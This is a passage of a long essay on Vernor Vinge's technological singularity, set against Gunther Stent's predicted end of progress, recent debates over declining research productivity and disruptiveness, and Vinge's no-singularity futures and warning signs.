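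He seems right about both. But this makes the claim less remarkable, because the same gap exists between people. Someone deaf from birth can become an expert on acoustics and still not know what an oboe sounds like. If this is the only sense in which we can't imagine posthumans, they would be strange to us, but their arrival would not necessarily mark a break in history.

Vinge had a better reason for thinking the posthuman case special. People usually imagine another person's life by putting themselves in that person's place, which works only if that person is a single individual with fairly stable boundaries. If the boundaries of strongly superhuman minds keep shifting, it isn't obvious whose place to take.

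Vinge still tried to describe such a life in a short essay for a British science-fiction convention in 1996. He began with bacteria, which pass genes between very different kinds, so that useful genes survive even when the bacteria that carried them are outcompeted. He also pointed to companies, which compete, merge and split up, usually without anyone dying. He imagined a network of billions of minds that worked in these ways, joining into very large selves to solve a hard problem, then dividing into smaller ones, some perhaps only of human size. When he attached the essay to his 1998 reply, he jokingly described it as one possible "flavor of unknowability". The comparison with bacteria and companies makes the organisation of such a world fairly easy to grasp, but it doesn't explain how it would feel to be one of the selves.

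### Vinge's reply

The criticism in 1998 surprised Vinge a little. People he had talked to earlier had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but these commentators mostly attacked the idea that the world after the singularity would be unknowable. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had an intuition that it was wrong and gave some reasons, but granted that several of them depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like.

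He defended the milder claim, that progress would be less knowable than in the past, without giving up the strong one. But he wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had seen "greater and greater plausibility" in a more level-headed view of superhumans, similar to Hanson's.

On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. People already depend on a great deal of unconscious mental activity. A superhuman might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose conscious self made decisions based on what a vast society of simpler agents sent up to it. Vinge took the idea of a mind as a society from Marvin Minsky.

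People could presumably talk to such a creature, but this might not help them understand what it did. An experienced doctor sometimes recognises an illness at a glance and can't say how. A superhuman with much better intuition might likewise be unable to explain most of its decisions, even to itself. People would then fail to understand those decisions, even if they were capable of following an explanation, because nobody could give them one. The arguments of Hanson and Deutsch are about what an audience can grasp, so they don't cover this possibility.

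Hanson replied on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", although Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". He found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". The central issue was now timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants survive and keep improving their technology for another billion years, we may find it very difficult to envision what they become. Vinge expected the same to happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

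The word "qualitatively" is another difficulty for the milder claim. Progress has often produced things that earlier people would not have understood, such as the microchip for a medieval farmer. But a baby from the farmer's village, brought up today, could learn to design one. If no amount of teaching could help people understand posthuman technology, that would be a difference in kind, but it would also be the strong claim about understanding, for which Vinge had no decisive argument. The other possibility is that people could learn any particular piece of posthuman knowledge, but new pieces would arrive faster than they could learn them. That version is easier to believe, but it makes the milder claim depend on speed, as Hanson suspected.

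Vinge later moved from the milder claim to a stronger one. After he retired from teaching, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". He made the flatworm comparison later still, and in 2008 he told Orban that he probably held the event horizon view more strongly than most people. These statements repeat the intuition and the comparison with animals without adding a new argument for either.

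### The Zones of Thought

Hanson teased Vinge for calling the posthuman world unknowable while clearly enjoying thinking about it. Vinge agreed that the speculation was fun, and added that if the transition is slow, speculating is "a matter of life and death". In a later version of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

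Vinge's own best-known trick is the setting of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and the novels that followed it, where the laws of nature vary across the galaxy. Near the centre are the Unthinking Depths, where even human-level intelligence fails. Earth lies further out, in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine is smarter than a person. In the Beyond, ships can travel faster than light and machines are much smarter. Outside that is the Transcend, where superhuman minds called Powers live.

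In this arrangement, the singularity depends on location rather than time. Characters of roughly human ability can share a galaxy with posthumans for thousands of years, because most posthumans cannot function fully where the characters live. A civilisation that wants to become superhuman has to move outwards, and its neighbours can see it leave. Vinge can therefore set a story after many singularities and still write characters whom readers can understand.

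He mostly shows the Powers from outside. Scholars in the Beyond study them in a field called applied theology, and know roughly how long a Power tends to stay interested in lesser beings, but not why it loses interest. When a human expedition accidentally wakes a hostile Power called the Blight, the characters soon recognise that it means to take over everything it can reach, and they act on that forecast, though they understand very little of how it thinks. So in his fiction Vinge allowed people to predict something about superhuman minds, which is more than he allowed in his strongest statements about them.

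The same novel contains the Tines, doglike aliens who live in packs. Each pack is a single person whose members think together by exchanging sounds. When a member dies and another replaces it, the person partly changes. The Tines are not superhuman, but the boundaries of their selves can move, which Vinge considered an essential feature of strong superhumanity. Readers get used to them within a few chapters. That suggests people can imagine unfamiliar kinds of mind better than the opaque wall implies, at least when a skilled human author has designed those minds for readers.

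In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge also suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. He gave the Zones as an example.

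## Stent's end of progress, and why Vinge thought superhuman minds could avert it

In *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969), Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, predicted that progress in the arts and sciences would end within a few decades. Vinge expected superhuman minds to make the world hard to understand, but he also hoped they would keep that progress going.

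Stent thought he had watched his own field run its course. According to Dickerson and Delbrück, two Caltech professors who reviewed the book side by side in the institute's magazine, its first half divides the history of molecular genetics into periods. In the Romantic Period, even physicists wondered whether the known laws of physics and chemistry could account for genes. The double helix of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out in 1953, suggested that they could. By the 1960s the field had reached what Stent called its Academic Period, when it was respectable and dull. He considered himself a romantic who was running out of frontiers. In the second half of the book, he extended the story to civilisation as a whole.

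### A drive that weakens itself

Stent thought progress had been accelerating for millennia. People formed the idea of it only about two hundred years ago, when the world began to change noticeably within a single lifetime. He attributed progress to the "will to power", Nietzsche's phrase, by which he meant the desire to master the outside world for one's own ends. He argued that success gradually destroys this desire:

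1. When life is insecure, people need power over events in order to survive, and they raise children who want it.
2. Those children grow up to improve technology and the economy, which makes life more secure.
3. Parents in a secure society raise children who want power less, so the next generation does less to improve anything.

Stent thought the decline began in the nineteenth century, when industry and liberal democracy made life in the West more secure. He saw the beats, and then the hippies who had gathered around his laboratory, as its latest stage.

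Feedback like this usually produces a balance rather than a stop, as when a thermostat turns the heating down in a warm room and up again when the room cools. The will to power would likewise recover if slower progress made life harder. Stent's argument works only because security depends on how much technology people have, not on how quickly they improve it. A society can stay rich without inventing anything as long as somebody maintains the machines, so nothing revives the will to power. Stent's future therefore includes a small minority of strivers who do the maintenance.

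### How the arts and sciences would end

Besides lost motive, Stent pointed to the history of the arts. He thought artists had spent centuries loosening the rules of style and composition, which made styles change faster and faster. By the 1960s composers were leaving notes to chance and novelists were writing antinovels. Once no rules remain, he argued, an artist can't depart from them, so a further change of style means nothing and each new work only adds one more experience to the stock.

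He gave different reasons for different sciences:

- Chemistry and biology have a finite subject matter, and researchers had solved most of the deep problems or soon would. In biology he counted three that remained: how the cells of an embryo become different from one another, how life began, and how the brain works. He expected biologists to solve all but the last, because a brain might be unable to explain itself.
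- Physics has no natural end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive, and it was less and less clear what physicists were ultimately trying to find out.
- Mathematics has no end either, since Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms people could write down will yield every truth of arithmetic. But evolution did not design the human brain for mathematics, and future problems might be too much for it.

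He added that research becomes less useful once people have conquered hunger, cold and disease. It also becomes more abstract, so its results mean less to people and fewer of them care to continue it.

Dickerson complained that Stent was having it both ways by claiming that chemistry and biology are at a dead end because they are finite, and that physics is at one because it is infinite. The two claims are consistent, because a finite science can run out of problems and an infinite one can become unaffordable. But since Stent could explain the end of either kind of science, his general thesis is very hard to refute.

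Stent expected a golden age if people avoided war. He called it the road to Polynesia, after a romantic picture of life on the Pacific islands. Most people would not need to work. Some would keep an interest in the world and enjoy its pleasures, while others would barely distinguish reality from imagination. He thought electrical stimulation of the brain might help keep them happy.

### The reviewers and the Neolithic revolution

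Max Delbrück, a biologist, led the research group that Stent joined at Caltech in 1948. He was persuaded by Stent's argument that progress would soon reach a limit, and called the book bold and important. He noticed that Stent treated Berkeley as a guide to student unrest everywhere and assumed that affluence would soon spread across the globe, but he considered these points details. The assumption about affluence matters, however, because Stent's mechanism works only where people are already secure.

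Richard Dickerson, a physical chemist, thought Stent had overlooked the one earlier revolution of comparable size, the invention of farming around 9000 BCE. He imagined a scholar of hunting from just before it, who admired the courage and skill of the chase. This scholar sees people pen up animals and scatter seed, and predicts that they will lose the will to hunt and waste their new leisure. Instead, farmers produced a surplus that supported full-time craftsmen, and cities and writing eventually followed. The scholar could not have foreseen this, since a hunter would have seen little use for writing. Dickerson thought Stent likewise couldn't imagine what people might do with their freedom once the scientific revolution had run its course.

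This is a good argument against trusting anyone who sees nothing left to do, but a weaker one for the claim that affluence leaves people's drive intact. Skeletons suggest that early farmers were on average shorter and less healthy than the hunters before them, so the Neolithic revolution probably didn't give most people the kind of security that Stent worried about.

Dickerson also conceded more to Stent than he seems to have noticed. He wrote that farming changed little for ten thousand years after its first rapid successes, and that most Europeans in 1700 still lived in a way an early farmer would have recognised. If science follows that pattern, the present kind of progress could stop for a very long time, and something nobody can yet name would take its place. That would refute Stent's claim that all progress will end, but much of his claim about science would still hold.

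Dickerson's other reply was that natural selection had favoured curiosity for as long as there had been people, so economic security would not remove it. He was probably right about this. Rich countries employ far more researchers than they did in 1969. South Korea went from poverty to wealth in about two generations and now spends roughly 5 per cent of its income on research, a larger share than almost any other country.

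Stent's argument about the arts has held up no better. Dickerson pointed out that Stent equated modern music with Arnold Schoenberg and John Cage and ignored jazz and rock. Artists who abandon one set of rules can adopt another, as minimalist composers did when they returned to a steady pulse and simple harmonies. In 1969, Kirkus Reviews called the arguments in *The Coming of the Golden Age* "provocative but not conclusive".

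### What Vinge took from Stent

Vinge cited Stent's book twice in his 1993 paper, first to support a remark about a glut of technical riches and again when he considered what would happen if machines never became intelligent. In that case, computer hardware would become very powerful but then stop improving, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. He wrote that people would probably regard this as a golden age, and that "it would also be an end of progress".

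Vinge described a future in which engineers still want to make progress and still have problems to solve, but the problems have become too complicated for them. He called this very like the future Stent had predicted, although Stent's people stop because they no longer want to go on or have little left to find. In 1998 Vinge also compared Stent's future to one in which people deliberately retreat into a traditional society. He took the outcome from Stent more than the reasons for it, so evidence that people have kept their drive does not count against Vinge.

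Vinge also noted that Stent himself, on page 137, named the development of transhuman intelligence as enough to invalidate his forecast. Stent treated this possibility as a qualification, whereas Vinge expected it to happen within thirty years.

Stent and Vinge also made conflicting assumptions about motive. Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage that someone will always want. If Stent was right that this kind of ambition was dying out, people might lose interest before they built a superhuman mind. But a few ambitious people could be enough to build one, and Stent himself expected a few to remain in charge of the technology.

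In the best future Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors and have a golden age that included progress, "overleaping Stent's barrier". Those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, and perhaps given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Their lives would look a lot like Stent's Polynesia, comfortable and idle, while others made all the discoveries.

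### Whether discoveries are getting harder to make

The journalist John Horgan took up Stent's view of science in *The End of Science* (1996). He argued that scientists had already made the great discoveries, such as evolution and quantum mechanics, and that the large questions still open might have no testable answers. In Edge's *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, he described the limits on science as social, economic, physical and cognitive. According to *Goodbye, Einstein*, Kenneth Silber's review in Reason, Horgan also expected society to drift into something like Stent's new Polynesia, and he also mentioned superintelligent machines as a possible loophole. Silber remarked that raising such an objection was practically the same as dismissing it. The objection is harder to dismiss now that AI systems do part of the research at the companies that build them.

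Horgan disagreed with Stent about the arts. He thought literature might go on without limit, because it depends only on imagination, while science is constrained by the physical world.

In *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?*, nearly two decades later, Horgan retracted nothing. He wrote that no discovery had been as revolutionary as relativity or the big bang, though the finding that the universe's expansion is accelerating came closest. The biologist Thomas Eisner had told him in 1996 that he was wrong to equate science with a search for great universal truths. Biologists had discovered how honeybees dance and how bats hunt by echo, which are facts about only a few species but were surely worth finding. Biology has a very long way to go by Eisner's standard but may have passed its peak by Horgan's, and no experiment can decide which standard is correct.

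The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues tried to measure the decline in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of the economy's overall productivity divided by the number of researchers. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites their main result, that research productivity in the United States has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. That is a decline of about 5 per cent a year, which halves research productivity every fourteen years.

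Most of this fall comes from the increase in the number of researchers, which by Bloom's figures rose about 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by less than half. Far more people now do research, and each accounts for less growth. This fits Stent's claim that discoveries become scarce, but contradicts his claim that people would lose the motive to do research and fewer would bother with it.

The definition also assumes that a fixed number of researchers should produce a fixed percentage of growth. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, traces this assumption to Paul Romer's growth model and explains that data from postwar America contradict the model's prediction that growth rises in proportion to the number of researchers. If researchers instead add a fixed amount each year, the percentage falls even though they contribute as much as ever. For example, adding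 one unit to 50 is growth of 2 per cent, but adding one unit to 100 is growth of only 1 per cent.

A falling percentage does not by itself mean that progress will end. Over the period Bloom studied, productivity rose by roughly 1.7 per cent a year while growth per researcher fell about three times as fast. A simple equation with that property is

growth rate of A = c·R/A³

where A is the level of productivity, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. If R stays fixed and growth starts at 1 per cent a year, then after t years A has risen by a factor of

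(1 + 0.03t)^(1/3)

That is 1.6 times after a century, about three times after a thousand years, and not quite seven times after ten thousand. Progress never stops, but there would be very little of it in any one of the later centuries. If superhuman researchers did a thousand times as much research from the start, productivity would end up only about ten times as high. But the exponent comes from human researchers, and it might be quite different for minds that don't share their weaknesses.

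Whether superhuman minds would share the limits of human researchers depends on why research productivity has fallen. Ritter reports that the White House science office appears to blame institutional problems at funding agencies and universities, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other possibilities, including flawed measurement and technologies becoming less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. It also describes what the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, each newcomer has to learn more before reaching the frontier, so careers start later and specialists understand less of one another's work.

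### The dispute over disruption

Growth figures show little about whether deep problems remain. A 2023 study in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk bears more directly on that question. It found that between 1945 and 2010 papers and patents became much less disruptive, meaning less likely to make earlier work obsolete. In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, Horgan cites the study as a sign that applied science is running out as well as pure science.

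Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, explain the measure, called the CD index. If later papers cite a paper without citing its references, it seems to have replaced them. If they cite it together with its references, it seems to have built on them. For each paper, the index is

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. Scores run from −1 to +1. With 10, 5 and 85 papers in these groups, the score is 0.05, which is close to average.

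A paper with no references has a B and an R of zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score. If a database is missing the reference lists of many old papers, past science will look more disruptive than it was. Vincent Holst and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel made this objection in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). They looked up 100 papers that their database listed without references and found that 93 actually had references.

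Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that this reveals a fault in the critics' database, not their own. Their database included 48 of the same papers and correctly recorded the references for 45 of them. The critics' sample also included letters, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, few of which cite anything. When Park and colleagues left out every paper without references, average disruptiveness still fell by about 15.5 percentile points from 1945 to 2010. For comparison, research teams grew by 28 points over the same period.

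*Nature* published a version of both arguments on 12 August 2026. In the title of their comment, as given by Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), the critics wrote that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline, a milder claim than the title of their 2024 paper. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, presented the exchange as a refutation of the critics. Park and colleagues seem to be right on this point. Missing references exaggerate the decline in some databases, but removing them does not make it disappear.

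It is less clear that the index measures what Stent and Horgan had in mind. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) rejects it as a measure of innovation altogether. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not fully resolved but showed signs of compromise.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey so far, collects 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Many of the studies apply the same index to overlapping databases, so they are not 105 independent tests, and Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the survey. Some of the studies don't use citations, but a few of those have a different problem. For example, a study of mobile phones found that each company's first product lines were its most disruptive, as one would expect, since they had so few predecessors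 to resemble.

The survey cites a study of 41 million papers in which the share of disruptive ones fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is correct, scientists still make breakthroughs as often as they did in Stent's day, but they also publish far more lesser papers. The survey also reports that the exceptions to the decline tend to be in young fields, such as fetal surgery and AI research after 2014. Old fields may well run out of major discoveries, as Stent thought molecular genetics had, but science as a whole would end only if new fields stopped opening.

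In 11,000 Japanese woodblock prints, later images were less disruptive than earlier ones, although disruptiveness within each school stayed level. This tradition moved in the opposite direction from Stent's prediction that art would end in styles that change too fast to mean anything.

### What greater intelligence would change

Greater intelligence would most clearly remove the limits set by the human brain. If mathematics continues forever but people can't follow it past some point, a better mind could go further. It might also explain how human brains work, even if it had the same trouble explaining itself. The burden of knowledge would mostly disappear for machines, because one that had learned a field could be copied, and the copy wouldn't need twenty-five years of education.

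Greater intelligence might only partly overcome the cost of experiments. A cleverer physicist might think of a cheaper way to test a theory, but probing smaller distances would still take more energy.

If the subject matter is finite, more intelligence only brings the end of progress sooner, just as better explorers would have finished the map sooner without finding more continents. Superhuman minds might complete chemistry in a decade instead of a thousand years, and then face Stent's barrier themselves. But Stent probably did not know how near the end was. In 1977, eight years after he counted three deep problems left in biology, Carl Woese and George Fox showed that a large group of microbes, now called archaea, belongs to a separate branch of life that biologists had not recognised. A few years later, others discovered that RNA can speed up chemical reactions, which biologists had thought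 only proteins did in living cells. If an expert could miss these, a superhuman mind might find much more.

Intelligence also does not guarantee a desire to make discoveries. Stent's mechanism works through childhood, so it would not apply to a machine that never had one, but even an extremely capable machine might lack that desire. People who made themselves superhuman would be more at risk of losing it, since they would presumably be very secure and could adjust their own pleasures directly.

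For people without superhuman minds, the loss of meaning that worried Stent would get worse. He thought people lose interest in science as it becomes too abstract to matter to them, and superhuman minds would probably make it more abstract. Those minds might absorb the technical riches that Vinge thought humans never would, but everyone else would face a much larger glut of them.

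## Vinge's futures without a singularity, and the signs to watch for

Vinge hoped superhuman minds would get past Stent's barrier, but he was never certain that anyone would create them. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told programmers not to believe any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. He recommended working out several credible futures, listing the symptoms of each, and then watching for them. He offered four:

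- The Machines Stop. Computing power grows exponentially and then collapses. Almost everything depends on semiconductors, so an electromagnetic pulse, or some flaw that many chips share, could disable most of it at once.
- Legacy Software Forever. Growth levels off, and programmers spend their time digging through old code or reinventing what it did.
- The Technological Singularity. Growth continues for long enough to create posthuman successors.
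- Ubiquitous Law Enforcement. Hardware improves for a few more years, and "malignant" improvements in software let governments police people through the devices around them.

Vinge considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future. But he kept returning to a second scenario, in which there is no catastrophe and the singularity doesn't happen.

### How progress could stall

In his 2007 talk, Vinge suggested that people might never work out how to "do the software". He called the early years of that future the Age of Failed Dreams, and described how it would come about:

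1. Programmers try to exploit more powerful hardware, and their projects fail in increasingly spectacular ways. Some fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it.
2. Customers lose interest in faster hardware because nobody can make proper use of it.
3. Manufacturers slow their schedules. Moore's law fails, although no physical barrier may be in sight.
4. Research on new materials stagnates, partly because the researchers lack new generations of computers.

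The fourth step makes the stall hard to escape because better hardware depends on that research. Simple, regular structures such as data storage would be the last to stop improving. People would end up with superb audio and video entertainment, and with enormous databases but not the software to exploit them. Most people would not be surprised that strong AI never arrived.

In Vinge's 1993 version the stall began with hardware design, but in his 2007 version it begins with demand, so the same loop could also drive hardware progress. A program that makes good use of powerful chips would give people a reason to buy more of them, and the sales would pay for better ones.

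Crooked Timber's 2005 blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge* raised a similar worry about the industry's move to chips with several processors working in parallel. It argued that software for such chips is much harder to write, that some tasks cannot be split up at all, and that there were signs Moore's law would eventually end. Many ordinary programs do still gain little from extra processors. But training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that thousands of processors can do at once, and this one use created an enormous demand for parallel chips.

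### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge gave the software problem a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It states that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory:

E = c·log(H)

Here E is the effectiveness of the software, H is the effectiveness of the hardware, and c is a constant. If H starts at 1,000, its logarithm to base 10 is 3. A thousandfold gain in hardware raises the logarithm to 6, so the software becomes only twice as effective. Another thousandfold gain raises it to 9, which makes the software only 1.5 times as effective as it was before that gain.

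| Hardware | Logarithm | Gain in software effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 3 | |
| 1 million | 6 | 100% |
| 1 billion | 9 | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 33% |

If hardware doubles every two years, each row takes about twenty years. To make the original software ten times as effective, hardware would have to improve by a factor of 10^27, which would take about 180 years at that pace.

The percentages depend on the unit chosen for hardware, because a different unit changes where the logarithm starts. But whatever the unit, each thousandfold gain in hardware improves software by the same amount, so exponential progress in hardware becomes linear progress in software. Software would still improve, but customers might well refuse to pay for a thousandfold hardware improvement that gives them the same small step as the last one.

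Vinge introduced the Counterpoint in 1998 as something a wise analyst might write in 2050 to explain why it had always been obvious that the singularity could not happen. He did not present it as true, and he admitted that he had not defined the effectiveness of software in quantitative terms.

This gap matters, because a small gain on one measure can be a huge gain on another. A system that gets each step of a task right 90 per cent of the time will complete a task of a hundred steps about once in 38,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will succeed more than once in three attempts. Its accuracy on single steps has risen by only a tenth, but a customer with long tasks would say it had gone from useless to useful. Something like Murphy's Counterpoint may therefore be true of accuracy on single steps without causing the stall that Vinge described.

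### Edelson's law

Vinge credited another law to Steve Edelson but warned that he might have muddled it. In the 2005 version, if knowledge grows exponentially, so does the number of inventions that people could make but don't. In 2007 Vinge applied the law to "important insights that are not being made", which he blamed on the failure of merely human minds to keep up with progress.

Such a backlog could build up because, if an insight can come from combining two known facts, each doubling of the number of facts roughly quadruples the number of pairs somebody would have to consider. For example, 1,000 facts form about 500,000 pairs, and 2,000 facts form about two million.

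But the law can hold even when people keep up rather well. Suppose researchers find nine-tenths of the important insights available to them. If the number available doubles, the number they miss doubles too, even though they still find the same share. So a growing backlog would not by itself show that human minds were failing. The backlog also can't be measured, because nobody can count insights that nobody has had.

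Edelson's law is almost the reverse of Stent's view that researchers would run short of important things to discover. Vinge expected such things to pile up undiscovered. He saw some comfort in the thought that slower progress might give people time to catch up, though he suspected that biologists would go on filling databases faster than anyone could analyse them. He was sarcastic ("Yeah, right") about the idea that people might even have time to rewrite a century of bad software cleanly.

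### What might follow the Age of Failed Dreams

In the 2007 talk, Vinge imagined three ways the next tens of thousands of years might go, and drew each as a path on a graph of technology against population, with no time axis. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he measured technology by the output of the largest single power sources. The path so far ran from 0.3 kilowatts and fewer than 100,000 people to power stations of 13 gigawatts and a population of billions, and the Black Death barely showed on it.

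Vinge called the first future "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction, the nuclear strategy of the Cold War. In it, environmental stress drives countries back to nuclear confrontation. On one "bad afternoon" they fight the war, and the survivors return to the Stone Age and gradually die out. Vinge was sceptical of some claims about nuclear winter, but he worried that planners on each side keep raising the damage they consider acceptable, and that very clever people with huge resources then work to make sure they can inflict more than that.

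The second, "The Golden Age", resembles Stent's future. Population falls peacefully to about three billion, and everyone gains a high standard of living. Vinge was optimistic because people who have hope, information and communication change quickly, often within a generation. He also wanted research on extending healthy life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to plan that far ahead. Even in this future, he thought it reasonable that the species would become something greater after 20,000 or 50,000 years. That change would be too slow for anyone to notice a break in history.

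In the third, "The Wheel of Time", natural disasters and destructive technology repeatedly bring down civilisation, and people rebuild it each time. The most useful people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who recover lost tools from old machines. According to Vinge, almost nothing was known about how deep or long such cycles would be, except that the worst could kill everyone.

In his notes, Vinge called the Wheel of Time "much more plausible" than the Golden Age but did not compare it with nuclear extinction. According to the Long Now summary, he thought it the most probable of the three. He was ranking only futures without a singularity, however, and repeated in his notes that a singularity was still the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

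Vinge thought the main weakness of all three futures was that humanity has only one civilisation to learn from. Doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people for decades, but nobody can compare thousands of human histories. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which might eventually share what they learned by radio. He also urged people to reject any major human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least a factor of ten.

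### The signs

Between 1993 and 2007, Vinge suggested several ways to tell whether the world was heading for a singularity or a stall. For some of them he described only one of the two futures, so the table fills in the other from his argument.

| What to watch | Heading for a singularity | Heading for a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Lasting unemployment that new kinds of job do not absorb | People who lose jobs to machines find others |
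| Ideas | Radical ideas become commonplace ever faster | They spread no faster than before |
| Very large systems | People grow or train them | People go on engineering them by hand |
| Research talent | The best research groups have no crippling shortage | Shortages hold research back |
| Large software projects | Some still fail | More fail, and more disastrously |
| Demand for hardware | It keeps up with Moore's law | It falls behind |

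The signs can give warning only of a slow transition. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a hard takeoff as one that might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. If the singularity comes that way, the signs could all be missing the week before.

### Work

In 1993 Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment finally arrived. In 1998 he made the test stricter by requiring that the unemployment persist and not just reflect jobs moving to new sectors.

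The best recent evidence is a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and the group RAISE US, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It found that the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. The shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while in the wider economy it had hardly changed.

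This is roughly what the early stages of Vinge's sign should look like, and the Burning Glass Institute blames AI in its report's subtitle for "narrowing the first rung of office careers". But the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that office employment would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020.

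The evidence more clearly fails to meet Vinge's stricter test. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 from April 2023, but the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In September, *El mercado laboral de Estados Unidos invierte la ecuación* (Rivera, 2026) described another Burning Glass analysis, which found that young Americans without a degree had their lowest unemployment rate since before the 2008 financial crisis, while young graduates were struggling. Demand for labour seems to have shifted from one kind of worker to another.

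Even the white-collar slump may be easing. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that the job openings rate rose to 4.6 per cent in October, the highest since May 2024, and that finance and professional services led the increase. But this is only one month, and the hiring rate barely moved, which fits the Burning Glass finding that employers are reluctant to take people on.

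Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, though some 11 million workers may have to change occupation. They expect much of the job growth to be in healthcare, construction and management. Their forecast is some evidence that AI of roughly the present kind won't cause lasting unemployment, but it would be of little use if machines became better than people at management too.

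So automation has probably reached higher-level work, as Vinge expected, but the lasting unemployment has not appeared.

### Ideas, systems and researchers

When Vinge began writing, it seemed easy to think of ideas that would take decades to enter the general culture. By 1993, he said, the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he joked that he might just be losing his imagination. He offered no measurement, and a good one is hard to think of. New products spread fast now, and ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release in 2022, but people can use a product without absorbing a radical idea.

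Vinge's own idea is a better test case, because he predicted that the idea of the singularity would grow more prominent until it became commonplace, and it more or less has. Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on the sort of runaway that Good and Vinge described. But Smith was writing 43 years after Vinge's column in *Omni*, so at least one radical idea took decades to spread.

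The clearest sign concerns large systems. Vinge wrote in 1998 that if programmers still relied on deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to get results from very powerful hardware with non-deterministic, biological methods, he thought the world was probably heading for the singularity. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

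In the April 2005 talk, Vinge described how this could work. Programmers would prove some small programs correct and engineer many others in the usual way. For the largest projects, customers would be unable to specify what they wanted but sure they would recognize it. Programming these might resemble evolution, the growth of an embryo, or teaching. Such software would waste computing power on a scale that would shock the programmers of 2005, and the waste would be hard to locate.

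This describes modern AI very well. Engineers do not write the rules a large language model uses to answer a question. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, train it on vast amounts of text, and then often adjust it further based on which answers people prefer. The timing was also good. In 2012, fourteen years after Vinge's guess, a trained network beat its rivals by a wide margin in a leading image-recognition contest.

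Vinge also expected people to trust such systems with their lives, as they had long trusted dogs. Driverless taxis that rely heavily on trained networks now carry passengers in several American cities. But he treated engineering and training as alternatives, and did not foresee that trained systems would write so much ordinary code. This sign is strong evidence against the stall he feared, but weaker evidence that a singularity will follow, since a new method can work well and still reach a limit short of superhuman intelligence.

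The sign about talent was missing in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said Meta was offering $100 million signing bonuses to lure AI researchers from rivals. A company that could get the same work from machines would have no reason to offer so much. Since then, AI has taken on a growing share of research at the leading companies, which may be easing the shortage of researchers. High pay for a few researchers alongside weak hiring of graduates fits another remark Vinge made in 1993, that truly productive work was becoming the domain of a smaller and more elite fraction of humanity.

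### Failed projects and the demand for hardware

Large software projects were failing often long before anyone could have blamed an approaching stall. In his 2007 talk, Vinge pointed to expensive failures at the FBI, the American tax service and air traffic control. The American Scholar's *The Software Wars* cites an older survey of 24 companies by an IBM consulting group, in which 55 per cent had built systems that went over budget and 68 per cent had built systems late. The companies had to redesign 88 per cent of the systems they finished.

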